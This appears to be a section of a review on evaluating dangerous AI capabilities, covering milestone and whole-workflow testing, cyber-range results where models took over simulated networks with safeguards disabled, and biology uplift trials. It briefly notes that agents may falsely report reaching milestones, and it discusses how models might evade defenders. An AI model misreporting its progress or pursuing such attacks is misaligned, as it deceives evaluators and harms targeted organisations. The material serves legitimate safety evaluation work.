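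In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) demonstrate a way to check whether a model's success from a saved state depends on which model reached that state. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and saved states that were exactly two actions from success. Two versions of a model then continued from identical copies of each state. One was trained only on demonstrations, and the other was also trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The demonstration-only version completed the task from 43.8 percent of the states it had reached itself and 58.6 percent of those the other version had reached. It had reached only 16 states itself, so the difference could be chance, although a second set of tasks gave a similar gap.

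They also tested transport directly. They measured how often each version reached a state two actions from success, and used a separate set of tasks to estimate completion rates from that state. They then predicted how much more the better finisher would add to the success rate when the better version had also done the early part of the task. The predicted value was 20.7 percentage points and the observed value was 24.2. This is encouraging, but the 95 percent interval for the error ran from −7.2 to 14.2 points, so a fairly large error is still possible.

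### Methods without a fixed list of milestones

Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing from rare-event sampling, which engineers use to estimate the chance of unusual failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies one such method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to language models. To test an agent this way, an evaluator might start 1,000 runs and score each one by how close it has come to the goal. The evaluator keeps the best tenth, copies them to get back to 1,000, and lets them continue. After four rounds, the estimated probability of a run getting as far as the survivors is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, subset simulation, which also picks its intermediate events during the test.

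This avoids prescribing a route, but it needs a score that recognises progress by any route. For example, if the score counts how many machines the agent has scanned, the evaluator will discard a run that found a password in a public backup. The evaluator must also be able to save and copy the whole environment.

Milestones are unnecessary for harms that take only one response, such as instructions for a dangerous chemical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

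### A procedure for milestone tests

1. Run the whole workflow first, perhaps 20 to 50 times, and grade only whether the agent reached the goal. If it succeeds several times, report that rate and don't use milestones.

2. Choose milestones that every known route must pass through in the same order. An attacker has to reach a file server before encrypting its files, for example, but doesn't have to get there through the web server. If there are separate routes, test each one and add the bounds together.

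3. Use a handful of milestones of roughly equal difficulty. For a task with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 and 100 tests per milestone, the standard error is about 10 times the true rate with no milestones, 1.7 times with two, 0.6 times with four and 0.4 times with eight. Further divisions add little precision and more chances to exclude a valid route.

4. Check each milestone by inspecting the environment. An agent may reach a milestone without reporting it, or report one that it hasn't reached.

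5. Start some tests from human-prepared states and others from states that agents reached by themselves, and compare the success rates. If the agent never reaches a later milestone, a stronger model or a person working with the agent may be able to produce a more realistic starting state. Supplying correct inputs at every stage tests something narrower.

6. Before testing, decide what a failed attempt would erase in the real workflow. People who defend such systems can help with this. If nobody knows, assume full retention.

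7. Let some runs continue through several milestones without a reset. If the runs that pass one milestone are much more likely than others to pass the next, don't multiply the rates.

8. Try the whole method on an easier version of the workflow, where complete runs do succeed, and see whether its estimate matches the measured rate.

9. Read the logs, especially when every test failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that missing tools, conflicting prompts, rigid scoring and needless refusals can hide an ability, while shortcuts can make an agent look more capable than it is. Ten failures caused by a missing tool are no evidence that the agent can't do the step.

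10. Report the bound together with the number of attempts it covers, what a failure erases, and the routes the tests left out. For "Implement paper", that would mean a risk below 1 percent for a campaign of up to 10 attempts in which the agent keeps its progress, provided that it follows the four listed milestones and does no better from its own states than from the prepared ones.

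## Running the whole workflow and comparing it with its stages

If an agent completes a workflow fairly often, evaluators can run the whole workflow and count the successes. But the count doesn't explain the failures, and their cause matters for safety. An agent that fails at one weak stage may become dangerous with only a better tool or a human partner for that stage. If the agent's work gets worse throughout a long run, help with one stage won't be enough.

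Evaluators can tell these cases apart with a paired design. They first test each stage alone, with correct inputs. Then the agent runs the whole workflow on its own outputs. Finally, the evaluators replace some of those outputs with correct ones and check whether the later stages recover. This gives up to three scores for each stage:

- A: the stage tested alone, with correct inputs
- B: the agent's work on that stage during the whole run, with correct inputs substituted
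- C: the same work, with the inputs that the agent produced itself

The total loss then splits into two parts:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B is the loss from doing the stage as part of a longer job, and B − C is the loss from errors in earlier stages.

### Locating the losses in a neuroscience pipeline

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this design on real research software. The scientists behind the pipeline use light to control particular neurons in fruit flies, film the flies and look for changes in how they walk. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking the flies on video to statistical tests on ten genetic lines. Writing the software for one stage takes a scientist hours to months.

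Claude Opus 4.6 (in Anthropic's tool Claude Code) and GPT-5.4 (in OpenAI's tool Codex) attempted each stage on its own three times. They also attempted the whole pipeline three times, with the instructions for all seven stages. The table gives average scores on the last stage, the statistical tests, where 1.0 is a pass.

| How the agent did the last stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with correct inputs (A) | 1.000 | 0.733 |
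| In the whole run, all inputs corrected (B) | 0.933 | 0.833 |
| In the whole run, only the fly tracking corrected | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| In the whole run, with its own inputs (C) | 0.467 | 0.300 |

Claude Code solved this stage in isolation, but neither it nor Codex ever passed it in a whole run. A failure somewhere was predictable, because neither agent could do the first stage, tracking the flies' bodies, even in isolation. Substituting correct tracking alone hardly helped, but tracking errors may still matter, because the agents also failed at a later stage, working out when each foot touches the ground, even with correct tracking. When a workflow has several faults, correcting one may change nothing, so evaluators should also try correcting them together.

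With every input corrected, Claude Code passed the last stage in two of three runs and Codex in one. For Claude Code, inherited errors account for about 0.47 of the 0.53 points lost, and weaker work on the stage itself for about 0.07. Codex scored slightly higher in the whole run with corrected inputs than on the stage alone, but this is probably noise because there were only three trials.

Other stages got worse without inheriting any errors. Horstmann and colleagues could score three of them independently of the agents' earlier work, and scores on all three fell in the whole run. On one of them, keypoint tracking, which locates 21 points on each fly's body, Claude Code's score fell from 1.38 to 0.70 and Codex's from 1.36 to 0.25.

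Some of this was sloppiness. Nearly half of the agents' model files for keypoint tracking and for recognising walking broke the required format, so nobody could evaluate them. The agents also put less effort into each stage. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for fewer rounds, and Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had used every time it did the stage alone. Tests of single stages can't reveal this loss, because it appears only when the agent has other work to do.

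Score B is harder to get for a cyberattack than for the fly pipeline. Each stage of the fly pipeline produces a program, which researchers can rerun on better data. An agent inside a network acts live, so the evaluator would have to restart it from a corrected state, and the agent's notes might no longer match what it finds in the network.

### Six independent subtasks, or twelve linked ones

Many benchmarks report stage scores taken from whole runs, and these scores are not the same as A. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital's patient records, two insurers' websites and a fax system. Agents attempted 135 administrative tasks, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment or appealing a refused claim. The researchers checked 1,698 subtasks, an average of 12.6 per task, and an agent had to pass every subtask to complete a task.

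In its best setup, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7 percent of subtasks and completed 51.9 percent of tasks. If subtasks succeeded independently at that rate, the number per task that would produce this result is

ln(0.519) / ln(0.897) ≈ 6

With the actual average of 12.6 subtasks per task, the agent would complete only about 25 percent of tasks if subtasks failed independently (0.897^12.6). It did twice as well because its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks, with about 175 failed subtasks spread over 65 failed tasks, or 2.7 each. Tasks with few subtasks also raised the completion rate. Whole chains on APIFlow-Bench also did better than the product rule predicted.

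The agent's subtask score already includes any damage from earlier mistakes, so the 38-point gap between subtasks and tasks doesn't measure what the agent loses by doing the steps in sequence. To measure that loss, Bedi and colleagues would have had to test each subtask separately, starting from a correct state.

The choice of unit also reverses a ranking. When the two leading agents worked from screenshots through their developers' own computer-use systems, GPT-5.4 passed more subtasks than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.8 percent against 78.4) but completed fewer tasks (26.7 percent against 36.3). Task completion is the more relevant measure for someone worried about an agent finishing a harmful job.

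### How a stage can be correct and still wrong

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) describes a failure that stage scores can hide almost completely. Its case study, FinSkillBench-Desk, links nine stages of an investment manager's work. The agent reads a client's mandate, which sets limits on the portfolio, then researches companies, builds a portfolio, checks it against the limits, and repairs and rebalances it. GPT-4.1, an older model, did this 33 times with correct inputs at every stage and 33 times with inputs it had produced itself.

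Every final portfolio met the mandate when the agent had correct inputs, but none of the 33 did when it used its own. Yet monitoring, stress testing, risk identification and repair all scored 1.000 in both conditions.

The cause was in the first stage, where the agent wrote the mandate in a plausible but nonstandard format. The program that set up the limits silently dropped those it couldn't find. Suppose the client allows no more than 5 percent in any one stock, and this limit gets lost. The agent then builds a portfolio with 9 percent in one stock. The monitoring stage checks the portfolio against the remaining limits and correctly reports no breach.

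Let f be the correct procedure for a stage, x the input the stage received and x* the input it should have received. Bek and colleagues gave a stage full marks if its output was f(x), but the client needed f(x*). These are the same only when the earlier stages produced the right input or their mistakes don't change this stage's output. Similarly, an agent attacking a network could record the wrong address during its first scan and then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong machine.

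The score for portfolio construction fell from 0.751 with correct inputs to zero without them, which should have prompted an investigation. But the error arose in reading the mandate, and that stage scored 0.5 in both conditions because the scorer checked the output's structure, not whether it was correct.

The contrast between 33 successes and none also exaggerates how much the handoffs hurt performance. In the first condition, every stage, including the last, received correct inputs, so the perfect result hardly tests the chain. In the second, the software for building portfolios could not express two of the limits, so part of the failure came from the tools. The study does show that this kind of failure can happen. Evaluators can catch it by scoring each stage twice, once against the input it received and once against the original goal.

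### Where the workflow ends

Changing where an end-to-end run ends can also change the result as much as changing where it starts. Software evaluations usually count a task as finished when the code passes a set of automated tests, but a working programmer usually also has to get the project's maintainers to accept the change.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made an early comparison of the two, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that a maintainer could merge as it was. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, too few to estimate how often passing work is acceptable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and METR estimated that fixing such a submission would take a person 26 minutes on average. The original work had taken maintainers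 an average of 1.3 hours, so the agent had done much of the job.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study with better judges. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written ones.

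METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the work that passed the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because, with 47 changes, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

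The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after review. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the agents could do. The models tested are also old, and the most recent is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Newer models still have trouble writing code that maintainers would merge. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raised those standards. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise gets a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent, down from 54.6 and 53.3 percent on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)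 reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

A solution that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points, so these figures aren't the share of work that maintainers would accept. The new tasks are also larger, with 89 percent more lines of code in the average reference solution, so the drop from version 1.1 doesn't isolate the effect of changing what counts as finished. Six models that were within 8 points of each other on version 1.1 were spread over 22 points on version 2.0. In Cognition's chart, SWE-2 is third on version 1.1 and last on version 2.0.

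Passing tests can also be too strict a criterion for success. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that check details the task never mentioned and so reject correct fixes. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues in its own sample.

The right measure of success depends on the claim being evaluated. A program that breaks into a server is dangerous if it works, even if the code is untidy, so a functional test is probably enough. Someone who wants to hide a flaw in a widely used open-source project needs a maintainer to accept the change, so a test score would overstate that risk. Evaluating claims that AI can do a software company's research also requires a measure closer to acceptance, because colleagues have to build on the code.

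### How end-to-end runs mislead

Whole runs take a lot of time and money, so evaluators tend to repeat a few workflows many times. FinSkillBench-Desk's 33 runs used one mandate, one model and one set of 30 stocks. They are good evidence about that mandate, but for a claim about investment work in general they are closer to one observation than to 33. The fly study also covers a single pipeline, and more trials would add little, since all three trials of an agent on a task had the same verdict in 73 percent of cases.

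METR's follow-up illustrates how much the choice of environment can matter. For all three projects combined, the models' acceptance rates seemed to be improving more slowly than their test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference was 21.4 points a year in the project Sphinx, but in scikit-learn acceptance rates improved faster than test scores by 12.1 points a year, though with wide uncertainty. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak. The evidence for a gap between acceptance rates and test scores is much stronger, because the gap appeared in every project.

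Small turn budgets make agents look less capable. In the main FinSkillBench study, which tested tasks separately, agents had 12 turns to finish each one. They ran out in 21 percent of the 17,820 runs. More than half of those failures came from one model, Phi-4, which used up its turns every time and scored zero. Under this cap, adding written guidance could lower a score. On stress testing, agents with financial software averaged 0.469 without the guidance and 0.281 with it. Bek and colleagues attribute this to the turns that agents spent finding and reading the guidance, though the agents also had to call the software differently.

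A limit on tokens has the same effect as a limit on turns, and long workflows reach it before short ones do. An attacker can pay for more tokens. Evaluators can rerun the workflow with, say, three and ten times the token budget to see whether the success rate is still rising. If it is, the measured rate is a lower bound on the rate the agent could reach with more tokens.

The instructions can change a score more than the choice of model does. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 percent of HealthAdminBench tasks from screenshots and 51.9 percent from structured text descriptions of the pages. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard reports that step-by-step prompts raise agents' scores above 90 percent. Bedi and colleagues left such prompts out of the benchmark's main results because agents are unlikely to get such detailed instructions in real use.

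With too little instruction, an agent can instead fail for making a reasonable choice that the evaluator didn't expect. Some HealthAdminBench subtasks require the agent to open a particular page, so it can fail a task despite reaching the right outcome. Bek and colleagues found that the expected answers in their stress test were fractions, although the data in the prompt used percentages and the agents weren't told which to use. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* traces similar faults to how open-source projects work. People wrote the original requests as part of a conversation, and the tests that came with a change were meant to check that change, not every valid solution.

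Horstmann and colleagues found it best to state the problem and the criteria for success without prescribing a method, and to have several experts check the task. Those checks also revealed bugs in the scientists' own published software. But giving agents a measure of success makes the work easier. With a clear numerical measure for keypoint tracking, agents submitted their best version in 9 of the 11 trials where they made more than one. For body tracking, agents had to judge quality themselves, and 6 of the 8 trials with more than one version ended with a version worse than an earlier one. If the real workflow has no such measure, the evaluator should still use precise scoring criteria but leave the agent to judge the quality of its own work.

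Partial credit has the opposite bias: it can make an agent look close to success when it never finishes. On HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer-use system passed 96.1 percent of the subtasks that involved finding information, but only 66.2 percent of those that required a decisive action, such as submitting a form. Averaging the subtasks obscures these failures because the easy ones raise the score. If an evaluator divided a ransomware attack on a company into 12 equally weighted steps, an agent that did everything except encrypt the files would score 92 percent without harming the company's data.

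Partial credit is still useful for early warning. Evaluators can report the share of runs that reached the goal as the main result and separately list how far the failed runs got.

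## Cyberattack evaluations: isolated challenges, simulated networks and defended networks

Hacking is one of the few dangerous capabilities with published results for the same AI models on both single tasks and whole workflows. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023 and publishes scores for isolated challenges and for attacks on simulated networks.

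### Isolated challenges

AISI's "narrow suite" has 96 tasks. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each task tests a specific skill, such as reverse engineering or web exploitation, in a self-contained setup. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten.

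Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 percent of the time. A difference of a few points means little at this level. In a later AISI comparison, reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, a gap within the margin of error.

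AISI also uses the suite to estimate time horizons. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, requires 80 percent reliability and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The token limit keeps scores comparable over time but understates what models can do. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. It's hard to know how far above, because on every attempt Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks, which would each take a human expert at least eight hours.

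Mythos Preview also failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks, even with a larger token budget. The two figures suggest that a task's length and the expertise it requires are different kinds of difficulty, although AISI may have used a different version of the model for each figure. An evaluator who reports results for only one kind of difficulty can make a model appear to have solved the suite or to be far from solving it.

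### Simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must plan an attack and carry out many dependent steps. The Last Ones represents a small company with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI planted weaknesses in both ranges, and nobody defends either. Zero Energy, which AISI built later, has stronger security and no planted attack route.

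| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
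| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Counting steps makes the April advance look smaller than it was. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but only Mythos Preview took over the network. Its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

The rise from three complete runs to six isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 37 percent of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence, because the April version never completed it. But failing a whole workflow can reveal little about a particular skill. The April version got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned almost nothing about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

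A press report by Tom Quinn described the April model as powerful on isolated tasks but weaker on complex attack chains. The model's scores, 73 percent on expert challenges and 30 percent on complete runs of the range, fit that description, but they can't show whether chaining steps together made the model worse, because the range's steps are much easier than expert challenges. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing 30 percent of runs would require a success rate of about 96 percent per step. At 73 percent per step, the model would complete about one run in 24,000. To measure the effect of chaining, AISI would have to test the range's own steps in isolation.

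### A network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack route that nobody put there. In The Last Ones, by contrast, AISI had guaranteed that a route existed.

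On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run; an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The models received an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than 15.4 hours. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a success rate above about 74 percent on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks because every run used the same one.

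In September, OpenAI's explanation left open whether Astra met the part of the company's Critical threshold that concerns novel, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy result evidence that the models can carry out such attacks.

The strength of that evidence depends partly on what "hardened" means. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's range was more hardened than its earlier ones, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some weaknesses. AISI had turned off one built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines' security updates dated from before September 2026. The range was therefore not fully hardened, so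 both findings can be correct.

### How the starting position changes the finding

A configuration error gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if they had already broken into the network.

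Zero Energy therefore provides evidence only about taking over a network from inside, which both Astra models did in every completed run. A model that rarely breaks in will rarely take over a company, however well it does once inside. But the results are directly relevant to an attacker who buys stolen access and so starts inside. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after the attacker has gained access, so AISI's published range results provide little evidence about breaking in from outside.

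AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Multiplying the results will still require the transport assumption, because a model that breaks in by itself may have set off an alarm on the way, or may have obtained a working account, which the models in the Zero Energy test lacked.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure what the models can do, and someone using the public version would get less help. No security team was watching, and the network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. But the models also had no internet access or human partner, which made the attack harder. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability in this environment, but their success rate against a company with active defenders could well be lower.

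### Four months behind or seven

The unit of analysis also affects estimates of how long defenders have to prepare. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far such models trail closed ones by comparing their performance with that of earlier closed models.

The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June, was about four months behind on isolated tasks, where it performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It was about seven months behind on the range The Last Ones, where it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also further behind on the range. It was five months behind on isolated tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier.

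AISI treats the range figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and many more isolated tasks. AISI also can't tell from the runs why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long attack. AISI could test this by starting GLM-5.2 just past the point where it stalled. If it then kept pace again, a single missing skill would explain much of the gap, and a person who supplied that skill could close that part of the gap.

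The difference between the two estimates is also smaller than it sounds. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are consecutive releases, so GLM-5.2 placed only one model lower in Anthropic's series on AISI's ranges than on its tasks. A calendar gap depends on when developers release models as well as on what the models can do.

The cyber range is the right unit for a claim about when anyone will be able to download a model that can take over a network on its own, even though the estimate is less certain. A defender deciding when to have protections ready should probably plan for four months, because being early does less harm than being late. Neither figure is a forecast of how soon open-weight models will match the jump that closed models made in April. That summer, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in a preliminary joint assessment that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was still significantly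 below the newest closed models (CAISI, 2026).

### Choosing tests by what each stage costs an attacker

An evaluator who can run only isolated tests can still choose them by looking at whole attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It analyses more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, selects seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware, and divides attacks into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. It then uses incident records and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and expertise. An evaluator tests models on those stages and measures how much the models reduce the time, effort and expertise needed.

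Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 10 on reconnaissance and 60 on writing an exploit. A model that does all the reconnaissance instantly saves 10 hours. A model that cuts exploit writing by 90 percent saves 54 hours, but the two might get the same score on a mixed set of challenges. Exploit writing then takes only 6 hours and the other stages take 40, so the bottleneck has moved. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the analysis as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues intend the set of attacks to change over time.

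This method improves the choice of tasks, but the scored unit is still the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges in the 2025 paper's benchmark, including one of the 12 hard ones, and the paper concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them operate at a larger scale. The effort a stage requires also doesn't show how likely an attack is to fail there. Hiding from a security team may take an attacker only a few hours, yet most attacks may end at that stage. Rodriguez and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they noted that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evasion.

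Whole runs measure the cost of an attack more directly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. To calculate how much an attacker would save, AISI would also need to know what a human team would spend on the same network. Thesis9 points out that the five months reported in some news coverage can't be used for this, because that is how long AISI took to build the range.

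### What changed for novices

RAND, an American research institute, reached opposite conclusions about the same hacking challenges when it changed who attempted them. In its earlier study, novices and more technical people worked with chatbots from August 2025. They had eight hours but almost never solved the harder challenges, and the uplift from AI was not statistically significant.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

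The first study scored a person with a chatbot, while the second scored an agent with a little supervision. Someone still relying on the first would badly underestimate what a novice can now do. The second study also used newer models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from using an agent. Its researchers operated Claude Code themselves, so their conclusion that anyone who can install it could solve these challenges is an inference, though a plausible one given how little they contributed.

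One model also used progress that a different model had left on a target. This saves time and money in a real attack, but in an evaluation it means that the second model did only part of the task. Evaluators should therefore restore the target before every attempt, unless the claim is about systems that someone has already broken into.

### Adding defenders

Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because models now defeat passive targets too easily. AISI similarly acknowledged in April that its ranges did not penalize models for actions that would trigger security alerts. Zero Energy's machines have automated protection, but there is still no person or AI system to respond to an intrusion.

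Both models succeeded in every completed run on the undefended range, but if defenders responded to intrusions, the faster model would succeed more often. If a security team had a 5 percent chance of detecting and stopping an intruder in each hour, an attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would succeed 45 percent of the time (0.95^15.4). One that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would succeed 11 percent of the time.

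The 5 percent is invented, and a real rate would depend on the model's behavior and the defenders' skill. A model that knew it could be caught might work more slowly and quietly. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build. A cheaper intermediate step would be to record every alert in an undefended run and ask experienced defenders when they would have intervened. This would probably overstate how easily defenders would catch the model, because it had no reason to hide during the run.

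### Whether isolated scores gave enough warning

Scores on isolated challenges did provide early warning that models would eventually complete whole attacks. In the year before a model first completed The Last Ones range, models went from failing every expert challenge to solving most of them. That spring, models with higher scores also did better on the range. GPT-5.4 solved about half of the expert challenges and never completed the range, while GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview solved about 70 percent and completed it in three runs out of ten.

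The scores were much less useful for predicting when this would happen. Sonnet 4.5 had a 16-minute horizon when it came out in September 2025, and AISI's February trend would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April. Under a constant hazard, a model with a 40-minute horizon would complete a 20-hour attack in about one of 800 runs. With a flatter curve, on which the 50 percent horizon is five times as long as that, it would succeed in about one of six. Both forecasts are probably too low, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time and the range allowed far more tokens. But an evaluator could have used the same data to argue either that a complete attack was remote or that it was imminent.

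By the time of Zero Energy, many isolated tests had little room left to show improvement. Irregular compared the two OpenAI models that had opposite results on that range. On Irregular's isolated challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent for network attacks and 85 percent for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on both. The gap was wider on Irregular's multi-step scenarios. A 15-point gap on single tasks can become much larger over a whole attack, but a score of 100 percent can't show how much longer an attack could be before the model starts to fail.

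AISI had range results as well as scores on isolated challenges, and was still surprised. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when AISI published the Zero Energy results. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that AI progress had changed the risks for every organisation.

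Evasion is the only skill in Irregular's comparison that still has plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, even though the same advance took OpenAI's models from no successes on Zero Energy to success in every completed run. A sharp rise in the evasion score would be a reason to test models against active defenders immediately.

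## Biology evaluations: question sets, single laboratory tasks and complete laboratory work

A model can carry out a cyberattack by issuing commands, but growing cells takes someone in a laboratory. For biological weapons, evaluators therefore usually want to know what a person can do with a model, and whether that is more than they could do with a search engine.

An uplift trial measures this directly. Researchers recruit people of the kind the claim is about, such as novices, and assign them at random to two groups, so ability and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet, which any attacker already has. Both groups attempt the same harmless substitute task, and the researchers compare how many people in each reach an endpoint defined in advance, such as producing a sample that passes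 a laboratory test.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the AI works alone. They define the uplift ratio as

U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. They also define a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which is above 1 only if people with AI do better than either could alone. U is hard to interpret when successes are rare. If one person in the AI group reaches the endpoint and nobody in the control group does, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but one lucky participant would be enough to produce it.

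### Question sets that models have outgrown

In 2025 models began to beat specialists on written biology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology, and participants have to pick out all the true statements in a list. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Developers could previously cite scores below the experts' as evidence that a model posed little risk, but they could no longer use the scores that way once models passed the experts.

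Britain's AI Security Institute has its own question sets. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people with PhDs or similar experience average 38 percent on the biology set, and the best models exceeded the institute's expert baseline by up to 60 percent. If that is a relative gain, the biology score would be about 61 percent, so a model can be far ahead of the experts and still get many questions wrong. The institute also found that models were up to 90 percent better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

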